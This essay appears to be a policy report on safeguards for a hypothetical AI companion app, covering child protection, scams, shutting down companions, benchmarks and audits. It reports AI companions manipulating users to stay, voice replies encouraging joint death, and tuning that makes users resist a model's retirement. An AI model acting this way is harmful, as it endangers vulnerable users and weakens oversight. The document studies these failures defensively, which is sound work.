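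Wren should not let anyone create a sexual or romantic character who is a child or is described as childlike, whatever age the creator states. It should apply the same rule to stories in which the user plays a child.

Checks on messages then have to catch what gets past these rules. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that published instructions for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's companies, told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. That is true of "girl" in ordinary speech, but in a sexual request, wrongly refusing an adult does far less harm than producing abuse material, so the model should refuse whenever the age is in doubt.

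Wren should offer sexual role-play only to users who have passed an age check. The check will wrongly pass some children, so Wren still has to act on what users write. If a user says outside a story that she is 14, Wren should stop sexual content without waiting for a second age check.

The companion should never ask users of any age for sexual pictures of themselves, and the app should not accept such pictures. Adults would lose little under this rule. If a child tries to send a sexual picture, the app should block it, tell the child that they aren't in trouble, and refer them to a service that helps young people whose images have spread.

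Image generation needs stricter limits than text, because an image can show a real person. After Grok's image tools caused an international outcry in January 2026, its developer, SpaceXSI, restricted them to paying users. Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Virginia argues that the restriction didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". SpaceXSI says it acted promptly to tighten its protections and works with the police against people who misuse the tool.

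The courts haven't ruled on these claims, but a payment screen is a poor safeguard because it lets the operator earn money from the images without restricting what people make. Virginia also alleges that users could still create such images through a separate app and website after X announced restrictions. Wren should run the same checks on every route to its image tool, and the tool should refuse to produce nudity or undress people in uploaded photos.

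The operator needs a procedure that staff can follow as soon as a check finds apparent abuse material. US law requires online providers that know of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but not to search for it. A trained reviewer should look at uncertain cases before the operator reports them, because a parent's photo of a rash could otherwise lead to a police inquiry. Staff should not copy the material or share it to get a second opinion.

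Reviewers also need protection. Chen and Hiniker's team avoided reading large amounts of intimate or distressing material in one sitting, and Rauh's team had a psychologist available. Both teams studied a few apps or users for a limited time. People who do this work every day need at least as much support, and the right to move to other duties.

### Characters that users publish

Suppose Wren opens a gallery where users can publish characters. Most creators will be harmless hobbyists, but some will publish characters that groom, bully or deceive. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers in Character.AI* (2026) lists characters that posed as adults and licensed professionals and encouraged children to hide content from their parents.

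Before a creator publishes a character, software should check its name, picture, description, opening line and any instructions hidden from users. The software should then hold test conversations with the character, including some in which the simulated user says she is 13. Every edit should trigger the checks again, because a creator could otherwise publish a harmless character and make it exploitative the next day. If creators submit 20,000 characters a week and the software flags 5%, reviewers will have 1,000 to read. At ten minutes each, that would occupy just over four full-time staff.

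Some characters will pass review and only later turn nasty. The woman whose companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave hadn't read the book he came from, and he seemed like a gentleman at first. Wren could require creators to disclose such traits on the character's page. It could also keep new characters out of search and recommendations at first, then review them again when they reach 1,000 users. Children should see only characters that a person has reviewed.

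The operator's incentives can undermine these checks. Rauh and colleagues report that Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot reward creators of popular characters with in-app currency. Linky's opening screen showed character descriptions suggesting incest. If the gallery promotes the characters people spend the most time with, creators have a reason to write needy or sexual ones, and reviewers will have to remove what the ranking encourages. Wren should not pay creators for popularity or rank characters by time spent.

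Characters that claim professional qualifications can be especially harmful because users may follow their advice. 404 Media reported that consumer and privacy groups had complained to the FTC and every state's attorney general about user-made therapist bots on Meta's platforms and Character.AI. Adam's Law will require reasonable measures to stop companions from trying to diagnose or treat children, with an exception for regulated medical products. A New York bill, S7263, would prohibit chatbots from impersonating licensed professionals and giving substantive responses that harm users, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

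Wren should reject any character that claims to hold a real licence. It can allow a surgeon in a hospital drama, but if a user asks about her own chest pain, the companion should drop the role and tell her to get medical help.

Impersonating a real person can harm them even if they have never used the app. An angry ex-boyfriend could publish a character with a woman's name, photo and private history, and strangers could talk to "her" about sex. Wren should require verified consent for any character based on a living private person. It could allow clearly labelled parodies of public figures, but no sexual or romantic versions. eSafety reports that Australian students have generated fake sexual images of their classmates, so these rules have to cover pictures as well as chat.

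Anyone depicted should be able to request removal without opening an account. Wren should take down sexual depictions of real people immediately and investigate afterwards. For other complaints, it can hide the character from search and decide within a day. It shouldn't delete a character just because many people report it, since groups can organise false reports against a gay character or a political joke. Creators need a way to appeal, and software should compare new uploads with removed characters.

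### Scammers

A scammer could publish an affectionate character that steers people towards a fake investment, or contact users directly while pretending to be a companion. Apps that mix people and bots make this easier. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky didn't clearly show whether a message came from a human or an AI character. Wren should label every sender and block characters from sharing outside links or payment details, or asking users to continue on another app.

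Dating and social media services offer some useful precedents. Chen and Hiniker describe the UK's 2023 Online Fraud Charter, under which platforms are expected to warn people about risky messages from unknown accounts, provide fast reporting routes and quickly remove fraudulent accounts. Meta warns Messenger users when a conversation with a new contact matches common scam patterns. These measures are designed to catch suspicious strangers, but on a companion app the fraudster may be behind a character the user has trusted for months. Wren should therefore check for requests for money no matter how long the relationship has lasted.

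A companion can also help protect users from scammers they meet elsewhere. If Dana says that a man she met online needs $2,000 for a flight to see her, her companion, Theo, can tell her that this is a common form of fraud and suggest that she call her bank before sending anything. Sometimes the man will be genuine and the warning will annoy Dana, but it does little harm if she is free to ignore it.

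China's measures require operators to show older users prominent risk warnings and respond promptly when those users ask for help. Both protections would be useful for people of any age, and operators can provide them without guessing which users are easily deceived.

### Privacy, sex education and adult content

Scanning users' messages and uploads intrudes on privacy more than the other checks do. A gallery check covers what someone has chosen to publish, and an output check covers what the company's own model has written, although the reply may repeat a user's secrets. Wren should get as much protection as it can from gallery and output checks, and avoid storing messages that it scans and finds harmless. It will still need some input checks, because the model may reply harmlessly to a message in which a child describes abuse or an adult describes abusing a child.

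A crude filter can block messages from the children it is meant to protect. Suppose that in one week 2,000 of Wren's users under 18 ask about puberty, contraception or consent, and 50 disclose sexual abuse. If the filter wrongly blocks 10% of these conversations, it will refuse 200 ordinary questions and turn away five children who disclosed abuse. Wren should therefore never answer a child's message with an error notice. An input check can change how the companion responds, while the output check blocks only sexualised replies.

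Adam's Law makes this easier because it expressly protects "age-appropriate information or resources" about abuse and other unsafe circumstances. The clause doesn't mention sex education, but ordinary facts about contraception aren't obscene, so the law's ban on obscene matter shouldn't apply to them.

New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Assembly's version of S9051B, has no clause like California's. It restricts outputs that "are, describe, or facilitate" sexually explicit conduct. It takes its definition of that conduct from a federal criminal law about graphic material, so a plain explanation should be safe. A cautious operator might still block the whole subject, even though a girl who asks whether what her uncle did was wrong may need an answer that names what he did. New York's attorney general could prevent this by adding California's clause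 to the regulations.

Wren's rules also deny some adults a feature they want. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he was drawn to the companion app Kindroid because it could create explicit images, which two rival apps wouldn't do. He would probably choose another service over Wren, perhaps one with weaker checks. There is still a strong case for refusing explicit images, because a mistake can produce abuse material or humiliate a real person. Written role-play between a verified adult and a fictional adult carries much less of that risk, and Wren has no good reason to ban it.

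## Changing or closing a companion

Removing a feature from Wren can hurt users who have built a relationship around it, even when the operator has a good reason. Few people would miss the feature if Wren had never offered it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 disruptive changes that companies made to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of them. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as an export tool or a refund.

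### Replika's sudden change

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the app's owner, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

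*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and from a quarter of all posts to more than a third. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Negativity didn't rise in the same way in early 2022 or after a later Replika update, which suggests the removal caused the increase. But people who post on Replika forums are probably more attached than most users, and the angriest users had the most reason to post.

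The researchers also asked 320 companion users how much they would mourn their original companion after an imagined update, on a 100-point scale. The average was 8 if nothing changed and 51 if the companion turned cold. Letting users go back to the old version lowered the average for the cold companion to 39. But offering a way back when nothing had changed raised the average from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Wren shouldn't put a "restore" button on every routine update.

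Even improvements can unsettle people. In a similar experiment, a companion that had only become better at understanding language scored 21, compared with 14 for an unchanged one. Participants were predicting how they would react to an imagined loss, and people may recover faster than they expect.

### Soulmate and GPT-4o

The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, questioned 58 users in the days before and after. Most described the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical, while others were only disappointed. Many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. One man told Banks of his companion, Anne, "I hope she can come back," according to Scientific American. Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks works, says many users turned to each other in online forums. It warns that people may grieve without support if nobody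 around them takes the loss seriously.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within days, after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Users demanded rights or a say in the decision in 28% of the posts complaining about losing a choice, compared with 15% of other posts, but the complaints about choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. This suggests that OpenAI caused some of the anger by removing the option to choose a model, and could have avoided it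 by keeping the old model available for a while. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most ChatGPT users felt.

### How large is the effect?

Do and colleagues had enough data to analyse 19 of their 30 changes. They used software to analyse 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, comparing the two weeks after each change with the 90 days before, and used unrelated forums to adjust for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5% after a change, while the odds rose by 10% for anxiety and 6% for stress.

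The odds of suicidal language rose 46% more after changes that removed something the relationship depended on than after milder changes. The odds of language expressing loneliness rose 49% more when companies offered no practical help than when they offered some. Much of the extra distress faded over the following days.

The estimates are uncertain, with a plausible range for suicidal language from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The software classifies wording, so it might count "she's dead and I can't go on" as suicidal when the writer is talking about a chatbot. The researchers also mostly chose changes that had already provoked complaints, which probably inflates the average.

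Even so, Wren should expect more crises when it makes a big change. If what happens on Reddit also happens in private chats, an 11.5% rise on its estimated 1,500 at-risk users would mean about 170 more at-risk users that week. Wren should schedule extra reviewers for the day of the announcement and the day the change takes effect.

### What Character.AI did

Character.AI gave users under 18 about four weeks' notice that they would lose open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed their access in late November 2025. This was more orderly than Replika's change, but a month is short for a teenager who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

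*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban a much-needed intervention, but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". The averages reported by Do and colleagues don't isolate the ban's effects. No published study seems to show how many of these teenagers felt better after a few months, moved to another app or got back in by lying about their age. The company probably never identified many of its child users, so even a careful survey would miss some of them.

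### Planning the end before launch

A company running out of money may be unable to close its product gently. Embodied, which made a companion robot called Moxie for children aged five to ten, shut down after a funding round collapsed. If Wren's servers and safety staff cost $200,000 a month, the company needs to set aside $400,000 for a 60-day wind-down while it can still afford to. Knox and colleagues also suggest insurance to keep the necessary systems running, or a contractual duty to release the code. Embodied introduced a community-run version intended to preserve Moxie's basic functions. Released code is more useful to people with technical skills than to a lonely user without them, and nobody may be responsible for its safety.

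An operator that rents its model also risks having the supplier withdraw it. Wren should negotiate a longer notice period with its supplier than it promises its users.

For a planned closure, Wren could follow this timetable:

| Step | When | What Wren does |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice | Day 0 | Tells every account holder in the app and by email, and stops new sign-ups |
| Explain | Day 0 | States what will end, when, why and whether it could return |
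| Reduce access | Days 30 to 60 | Limits chat to an hour a day, then to half an hour from day 45, with exceptions for crises |
| Allow export | Days 0 to 90 | Offers a readable copy of conversations, including for 30 days after chat ends |
| Offer support | Days 0 to 90 | Staffs crisis reviews, links to helplines and keeps the user forum open |
| Stop billing | Day 0 | Cancels renewals and refunds unused time |
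| Delete data | Day 90 | Deletes everything except records it must legally keep, and confirms this by email |

The announcement could begin, "Wren will close on 30 June, and your companion won't be available after that. We can no longer afford to run it." Phrases such as "the next step in our journey" would leave people unsure whether their companion was about to disappear.

The refund rule needs particular care for lifetime subscriptions, which Replika has sold for $299.99. Wren should either decide in advance how much to refund lifetime subscribers or not sell lifetime plans.

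The 60-day notice period is a judgement. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, particularly if they were more attached. In their own analysis, poor communication made no clear difference at first, but depressive language later rose faster when communication had been poor. Longer notice gives people time to export their chats and tell a friend, though it may also mean two months of dread. The effect of reducing access in stages is even less certain. It might help users fill their evenings with something else, or it might make them feel the loss three times. Wren should let users skip the stages and choose their own last day. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more closure when users chose the ending, although people who choose to leave may already be more prepared for it.

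China's December 2025 draft rules would have required operators to handle feature withdrawals and service failures properly, for example by giving advance notice or issuing a public statement. The draft set no minimum notice period, so an operator could have complied by giving notice the evening before. Operators should check the wording of the final measures.

A model update needs a different timetable because the companion continues. Wren could offer the old and new versions side by side for two months so users can try the new one before switching. It must also tell them truthfully whether they can switch back. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion. This seems to conflict with De Freitas's experiment, where a way back reduced mourning, but users in that experiment were promised a definite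 option. A working button that restores the old version until a stated date may help, while hints that it might return someday could keep people waiting.

### Should the companion say goodbye?

One user in Lai's study wrote of a GPT-4o companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." A farewell in character could give such users a clear ending. But it could also be cruel, because a model playing a character who is about to vanish may well beg for its life.

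Knox and colleagues mention a gentler precedent in Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s. Some found a partner and left home if their owners raised them well, whereas neglected ones died and distressed the children caring for them. A happy departure suits a toy, but if Theo told Dana that he was off to travel the world, that would be a lie about a business decision, and she might wait for him to come back.

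The app should tell users that a companion is closing, and adults should then be able to choose a last conversation. Staff should check the text of Theo's closing message, which can include one or two details that Dana approves: "This is our last chat. You got through the resit, and Priya knows how hard it was. Goodbye, Dana." The message follows the same rules as Theo's everyday goodbyes. For children, the app itself should say goodbye, because a child may find it harder than an adult would to treat the character's farewell as a script.

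Some users will find any farewell tasteless. OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, which made some users' loss part of a product demonstration. Wren should keep its goodbyes private and optional.

### When a feature has to go today

Suppose Wren finds that when users talk about dying, its new voice mode sometimes tells them it would be peaceful to die together. This happens to one user in 10,000 each week, or 100 people. Giving 60 days' notice before turning off voice mode would expose roughly 860 more, so Wren should turn it off within the hour.

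Wren can still do the rest of the procedure after turning off voice calls. The app should immediately tell users: "We've turned off voice calls because they gave some people dangerous replies. You did nothing wrong, and your companion didn't choose this. You can still chat by text." The second sentence matters because many Replika users experienced the filter as rejection by their partner. Wren should contact the people who received the dangerous replies, add crisis reviewers, refund anyone who paid for calls and say when it will next update users, even if it has no fix by then.

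A removal should also affect as few features and users as safety allows. Replika's regulator was worried about children, but Luka took role-play away from adults too. With reliable age checks and a separate switch for each feature and age group, it might have protected children without taking role-play away from every adult. A company has to build those switches before an emergency. If Wren can't tell which users are at risk, it should remove the feature for everyone and accept that this will hurt some of them.

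### Continuity or correction?

Restoring an older version is not a solution if its behaviour was the problem. Users may like a model because it flatters them, and may sincerely describe correcting it as the death of a friend. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

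This has some merit, but an operator could use it to dismiss every complaint as a symptom. Some of the GPT-4o protesters had lost a tool they used for work, and others may have been right that the old model suited them better. Their objections are evidence of what users lose when a model changes, whatever caused their attachment.

When a change prevents deaths or serious abuse, Wren should make it even if users object, but their wishes should affect how it does so. When the change mainly saves money or improves test scores, Wren has much less reason to impose it and should keep the old version available for a fixed period, perhaps six months. During that period, Wren has to run, test and repair both versions. Most real changes fall between these cases. For those, Wren should publish its evidence and explain what harm it is trying to prevent, so that users can at least argue with the decision.

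### Does export help people leave?

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of 14 studies (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), reports that some users take their exported chats and their companion's personality traits to another service and write prompts to clone the companion. Others avoid chatbots altogether after losing a companion.

Cloning could prolong a dependence that closure might have ended, perhaps on a service with weaker safeguards. But users who can't export anything are more dependent on the original company and have to accept whatever it does next. Export doesn't always make a companion portable. One person in Lai's study, who saw the companion as inseparable from the model, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." There seems to be no research comparing people who rebuilt a companion with people who let it go.

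Without that evidence, adults should decide for themselves. Wren should give users their conversations in a readable form and, on request, a separate file of memories and character settings. It shouldn't recommend a replacement or take a fee for sending users to one. It should ask for a password before each export and warn that the file contains everything they confided, since a controlling partner could find it on a shared laptop.

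Children should also get copies of their conversations, which may include things they want to remember or show to someone they trust. Wren doesn't need to give them a file for recreating the character. Withholding it only makes recreating the character less convenient, because a determined 15-year-old could still paste the transcript into another chatbot. It would do more good to use the notice period to help him find someone to talk to after the app closes.

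## Testing the safeguards and reporting failures

Most of the rules suggested for Wren are guesses until someone tests them. A companion might respond perfectly to goodbyes in internal tests but plead with a real user to stay at two in the morning. A reminder might shorten sessions but leave people feeling worse. Wren's operator needs to test what the model writes and, separately, how it affects users.

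### Scripts and simulated users

The cheapest test is a script, a fixed set of messages that Wren sends to the companion, such as 300 different goodbyes. Wren checks each reply against the rule and can rerun the set after every change to the model to see whether anything has broken. A companion that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about once in 20 attempts, so a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures. Scripts also can't react to what the companion writes, and a developer who trains the companion on them can pass the test without fixing the behaviour.

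Simulated users, played by a second model as in the tests for possessiveness, can react to the chatbot's replies, but they may not behave much like real people. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes early simulated users that wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then told them to leave if they weren't getting anything useful, and many ended their conversations in apparent frustration.

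Neither method can show whether a safeguard helps anyone, since no real user takes part.

### What the benchmarks have found

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk. It has 100 invented users, including 10 at no risk who serve as a control group. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations with each user. A judging model then answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. Each chatbot gets a grid of ratings instead of a single score. A full run costs about $220, which even a small operator can afford.

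The benchmark covers only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups, timers or human review, so Wren could score well even if its crisis button were broken.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products through their public interfaces, which is closer to what users experience. Its benchmark, MIRROR-Eval, has 960 conversations in which a model plays one of six people, such as a teenage boy or an elderly widow. Half the conversations involve suicidal thoughts and half involve a suicide plan. GPT-5.4 checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour and seven kinds of protective behaviour.

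At least five harmful marks appeared in 77% of conversations with Replika and in 85% to 93% of those with three Character.AI characters. The figure was 83% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the simulated user had a suicide plan, 71% of the companion apps' conversations contained at least one reply that glorified suicide, moved the user towards it or gave harmful instructions. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations, so recognition alone wasn't enough.

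Three characters can't represent the tens of millions on Character.AI, and the researchers deliberately included a hostile one, a bully. But the "best friend" did almost as badly. The results apply to the products as they were between May and July 2026.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious test of ordinary companionship, covering 28 models in Chinese and English. Its simulated users confide more when the model earns their trust and withdraw when it lectures or rushes them. Three judging models score each model from 1 to 10 on ten abilities, including challenging the user and tolerating uncertainty. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 effectively tied for first in English, at about 8.2. Models built for role-play came near the bottom. The most common failing was warmth without much useful support.

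CompanionBench has no human baseline, and each conversation lasts only 20 turns. It also counts deeper confiding as a success. That is a reasonable measure of a good listener, but people could also find it hard to leave a companion that draws out their secrets quickly.

Emotional reliance is the hardest of these to test with simulated users, because it develops in real people over time. *From Reliance to Overreliance* uses chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Five people labelled 114 conversations for 14 behaviours linked to overreliance. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%. One message was enough for a conversation to count, and fewer than 10% of users' messages contained any of the behaviours, so the 63% is not a rate of dependence. Openly available models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily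 in at least one set-up. An operator has to choose its set-up in advance, so its results will probably be somewhat worse.

Public benchmarks are a starting point, but the enacted text of Adam's Law posted on GovBuddy requires an operator that relies on them alone to justify not running other evaluations. Wren should run its own tests of its characters, memory and buttons, and keep some of those tests secret from the people who train the model.

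### When one model grades another

Reading 960 conversations by hand is slow, so all of these projects except the study of donated chats use a model as the judge. Such judges favour models from their own company. CompanionBench measured this bias at 0.2 to 0.3 points, as large as the gap between first and fourth place in its English ranking. Using judges from several companies reduces the bias, and the researchers also corrected for how strict each judge was.

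MIRROR-Eval uses a single judge, GPT-5.4, which could favour GPT-5.5 because the same company makes both. Favouritism is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 17% against 77%, and Claude did better than GPT-5.5. A bigger weakness is that six outside experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour but didn't check whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly.

VERA-MH has better evidence on this point. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the judging model scored 0.81 against their consensus. The model's higher score doesn't show that it judges better than a clinician, because a consensus evens out differences between individual raters. The clinicians also worked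 for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and tested an earlier version of it. They gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, and the model's agreement with clinicians doesn't show that the conversations resemble those of real users.

Results elsewhere vary. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, but reliability depended heavily on the task, the scoring guide and the model. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites a mental health study that found very little agreement. It suggests that broad criteria and a ten-point scale may have been the cause, so narrow yes-or-no questions seem safer.

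A judge can have high overall agreement and still be useless. If 5% of replies are harmful, a judge that passes every reply is right 95% of the time. Wren should have clinicians grade a sample that includes plenty of known bad replies and report how many of those the judge missed.

### Clinicians and young people's advocates

Clinicians can also look for problems that the test questions don't cover. For example, a reply may include the right helpline but sound so cold that a desperate person closes the app.

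Young people and their advocates know, for example, which slang means self-harm this year, how a 14-year-old would get around a time limit, and whether a parental alert would make her stop talking. A few advisers can find a problem but can't show how common it is. Wren shouldn't ask teenagers to provoke a chatbot into discussing suicide. Adults can do that, and young advisers can review the scripts and screens with support available.

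California will require operators that admit children to test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Operators must do this by 1 January 2028 and every two years after that.

### Releasing a safeguard in stages

Wren could release a new feature to 1% of its users first, or 10,000 people, which limits the damage if something goes wrong. But a failure that affects one user in 10,000 each week has a 37% chance of not appearing in that group in the first week, so a first week without failures is weak evidence that the feature won't cause rare disasters.

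A randomised trial can show whether a safeguard helps, but some participants have to go without it. This is fair when nobody knows whether the safeguard works and the participants have agreed to be placed in either group. It would be indefensible to hide the crisis line from half of Wren's users to see whether more of them died, and Wren can't withhold any safeguard the law requires.

For protections like these, a developer can compare two versions, such as a crisis button that offers texting first and one that offers calling first. Children need a parent's permission to take part and must also agree themselves, and both test groups should keep the cautious settings. Some of the most important safeguards will therefore never be tested in a clean trial.

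### A trial of a break reminder

Suppose Wren wants to test a notice that appears after an hour: "You've been talking for an hour. Would you like to save your place and stop here?" It recruits 30,000 adults in places where the law doesn't require such a notice and gives the reminder to half of them for eight weeks. Both groups keep crisis support and plain goodbyes. Wren writes the plan down before it starts:

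| Part of the plan | Wren's choice |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Share of people who tried to cut back that week and failed, measured at week eight |
| Measure of harm | Share whose wellbeing has fallen by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale since the start |
| Subgroup | The 10% who used Wren most in the four weeks before the trial |
| Stopping rule | Turn the reminder off if the measure of harm is at least one percentage point higher with it, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 trials |

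Wren selects heavy users by their use before the reminder, because the reminder could change who counts as heavy afterward. Wren could also add the dependence questions from Liu and colleagues' survey of adults in China. Those questions have no clinical cut-off, so Wren could compare average scores but couldn't count how many people are "dependent".

If 12,000 people in each group answer the survey and 3% of those without the reminder report a failed attempt, the trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.4%. Each group has only 1,200 heavy users. If 12% of them report a failed attempt without the reminder, the trial can reliably detect only a fall to about 8.5%, so Wren should invite extra heavy users.

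Someone outside the product team checks the results at weeks two, four and six, and at the end. The threshold for stopping is strict because four checks at the usual one-in-20 level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about one in eight. A death or serious injury leads to a review the same day, whatever the totals are.

At week six, the invented results look like this:

| Result | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
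|---|---|---|
| Average session | 48 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Daily time on Wren | 70 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Daily time on other companions, as users report it | 10 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Tried to cut back and failed | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Wellbeing down by 10 points or more | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Wellbeing down by 10 points or more, heavy users only | 9% | 15% |

Sessions are a quarter shorter, but people have moved almost all of the saved time to other companions, and their attempts to cut back fail as often as before. Another 180 people feel substantially worse, 72 of them heavy users. A team that tracked only session length would count the reminder as a success. The stopping rule applies, so Wren turns the reminder off.

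The figures don't show why this happened. The notice may have interrupted people in the middle of something painful, or the other apps may have treated them badly. Wren should ask some of these people, and might then test delaying the notice until a lull.

Wren should also email the survey to people who left the app during the trial and count them in their original group. Otherwise, if a reminder drove away the unhappiest users, it would appear to have made the remaining users happier.

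### Monitoring after launch

Tests before launch take minutes or weeks, but people may use a companion for years. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* that providers keep updating models, instructions and memory features. They recommend repeated audits over time, records of each version and a public log of changes that affect safety. Wren should rerun its tests after its own updates, and also every month in case a supplier has altered the model without telling it.

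Wren's weekly survey can show whether more people are struggling, but not why. A January rise in failed attempts to cut back could come from a new model or from New Year's resolutions.

If Wren also looks for dependence in chats that users have agreed to share, it needs criteria that don't flag contented users. The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, exclude long conversations, affectionate names and even extended emotional support when the person still has other support and is coping. *From Reliance to Overreliance* recommends responding to recurring patterns instead of single messages.

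### What eSafety found at four companies

Regulators can make companies answer questions about their safeguards. In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi about their practices from July to September that year, and eSafety (2026) published the results in March. All four had relied on app store ratings or users' own statements of their age. The table draws on eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*:

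| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None | None |
| Directed users to help when their messages mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checked models' output for new child abuse material | All relevant models | All but one | None | Half |
| Had testers try to make the models misbehave | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |

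Nomi's seven employees shared the safety work. The company suspended users for only seven days if they repeatedly asked for child abuse material. Neither Nomi nor Chai said that it reported such material to the authorities. Character.AI reported known abuse images that users uploaded, but not new material it detected in their prompts.

eSafety didn't verify the answers, and they don't always fit together. It lists Chai among the companies that didn't direct users to help, yet Chai also told the regulator that it switched to a model that provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm".

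The companies also knew little about how well their tools worked. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its detection tools, and Nomi no longer recorded them. Chai could describe its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI used other measures, such as how many of its detectors' alerts were correct.

Some of this has changed. According to eSafety, Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s, and Nomi promised further age checks. Chai ended free access in Australia, which may keep out some children but doesn't verify users' ages.

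Chub AI blocked all Australian users. The full report dates the block to 1 October 2025, before the formal notice went out, so the notice itself can't have caused it. Before the block, Australians who looked for some of its companions saw a message advising them to "use a VPN", which would hide their location.

Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reports that the eSafety Commissioner praised Character.AI for "taking important steps". Public questioning can evidently get some companies to act, but it can't show whether the new measures work.

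### California's audits

Adam's Law requires operators that admit children to have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before a companion's first release if that is later, and then every two years. A substantial change that increases the risk to children needs another audit before release. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt until 2032.

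The exemption spares small companies a large audit bill, but it covers most of the market for dedicated companions. Character.AI, with revenue of about $30 million a year, would have been exempt. The audits will therefore apply mainly to the makers of big general assistants, even though eSafety found the widest gaps at the smallest firms. Wren should at least pay for an outside test of its crisis responses.

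The auditor reports whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describes how the operator tested its protections. An operator could follow every procedure and still make children miserable if nobody measures how its product affects them.

Auditor independence depends partly on a second law, AB 1405. If it takes effect by 1 January 2027, Adam's Law drops its own detailed independence rules, including a ban on tying the auditor's fee to the result, and the requirement that the lead auditor certify the findings under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 will probably take effect by then, because Governor Newsom has signed it, according to CIO Dive.

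From 2029, anyone who conducts an audit covered by AB 1405 must be on a state register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. An earlier draft also barred them from working for the company for a year after the audit.

The operator still chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again. Wren could reduce that pressure by appointing an auditor for a single fixed term and agreeing in advance that the auditor will write the public summary.

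By default, the operator writes the report. The operator must send a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days and post a "high-level" summary online within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause, with trade secrets removed, and must keep it confidential. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing the exact test messages would help companies train their products to pass and help abusers avoid detection. But parents can't compare two products using general reassurances. A useful summary would give the version tested, the number of tests, the failure rates and the problems that remain.

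### Auditors and private chats

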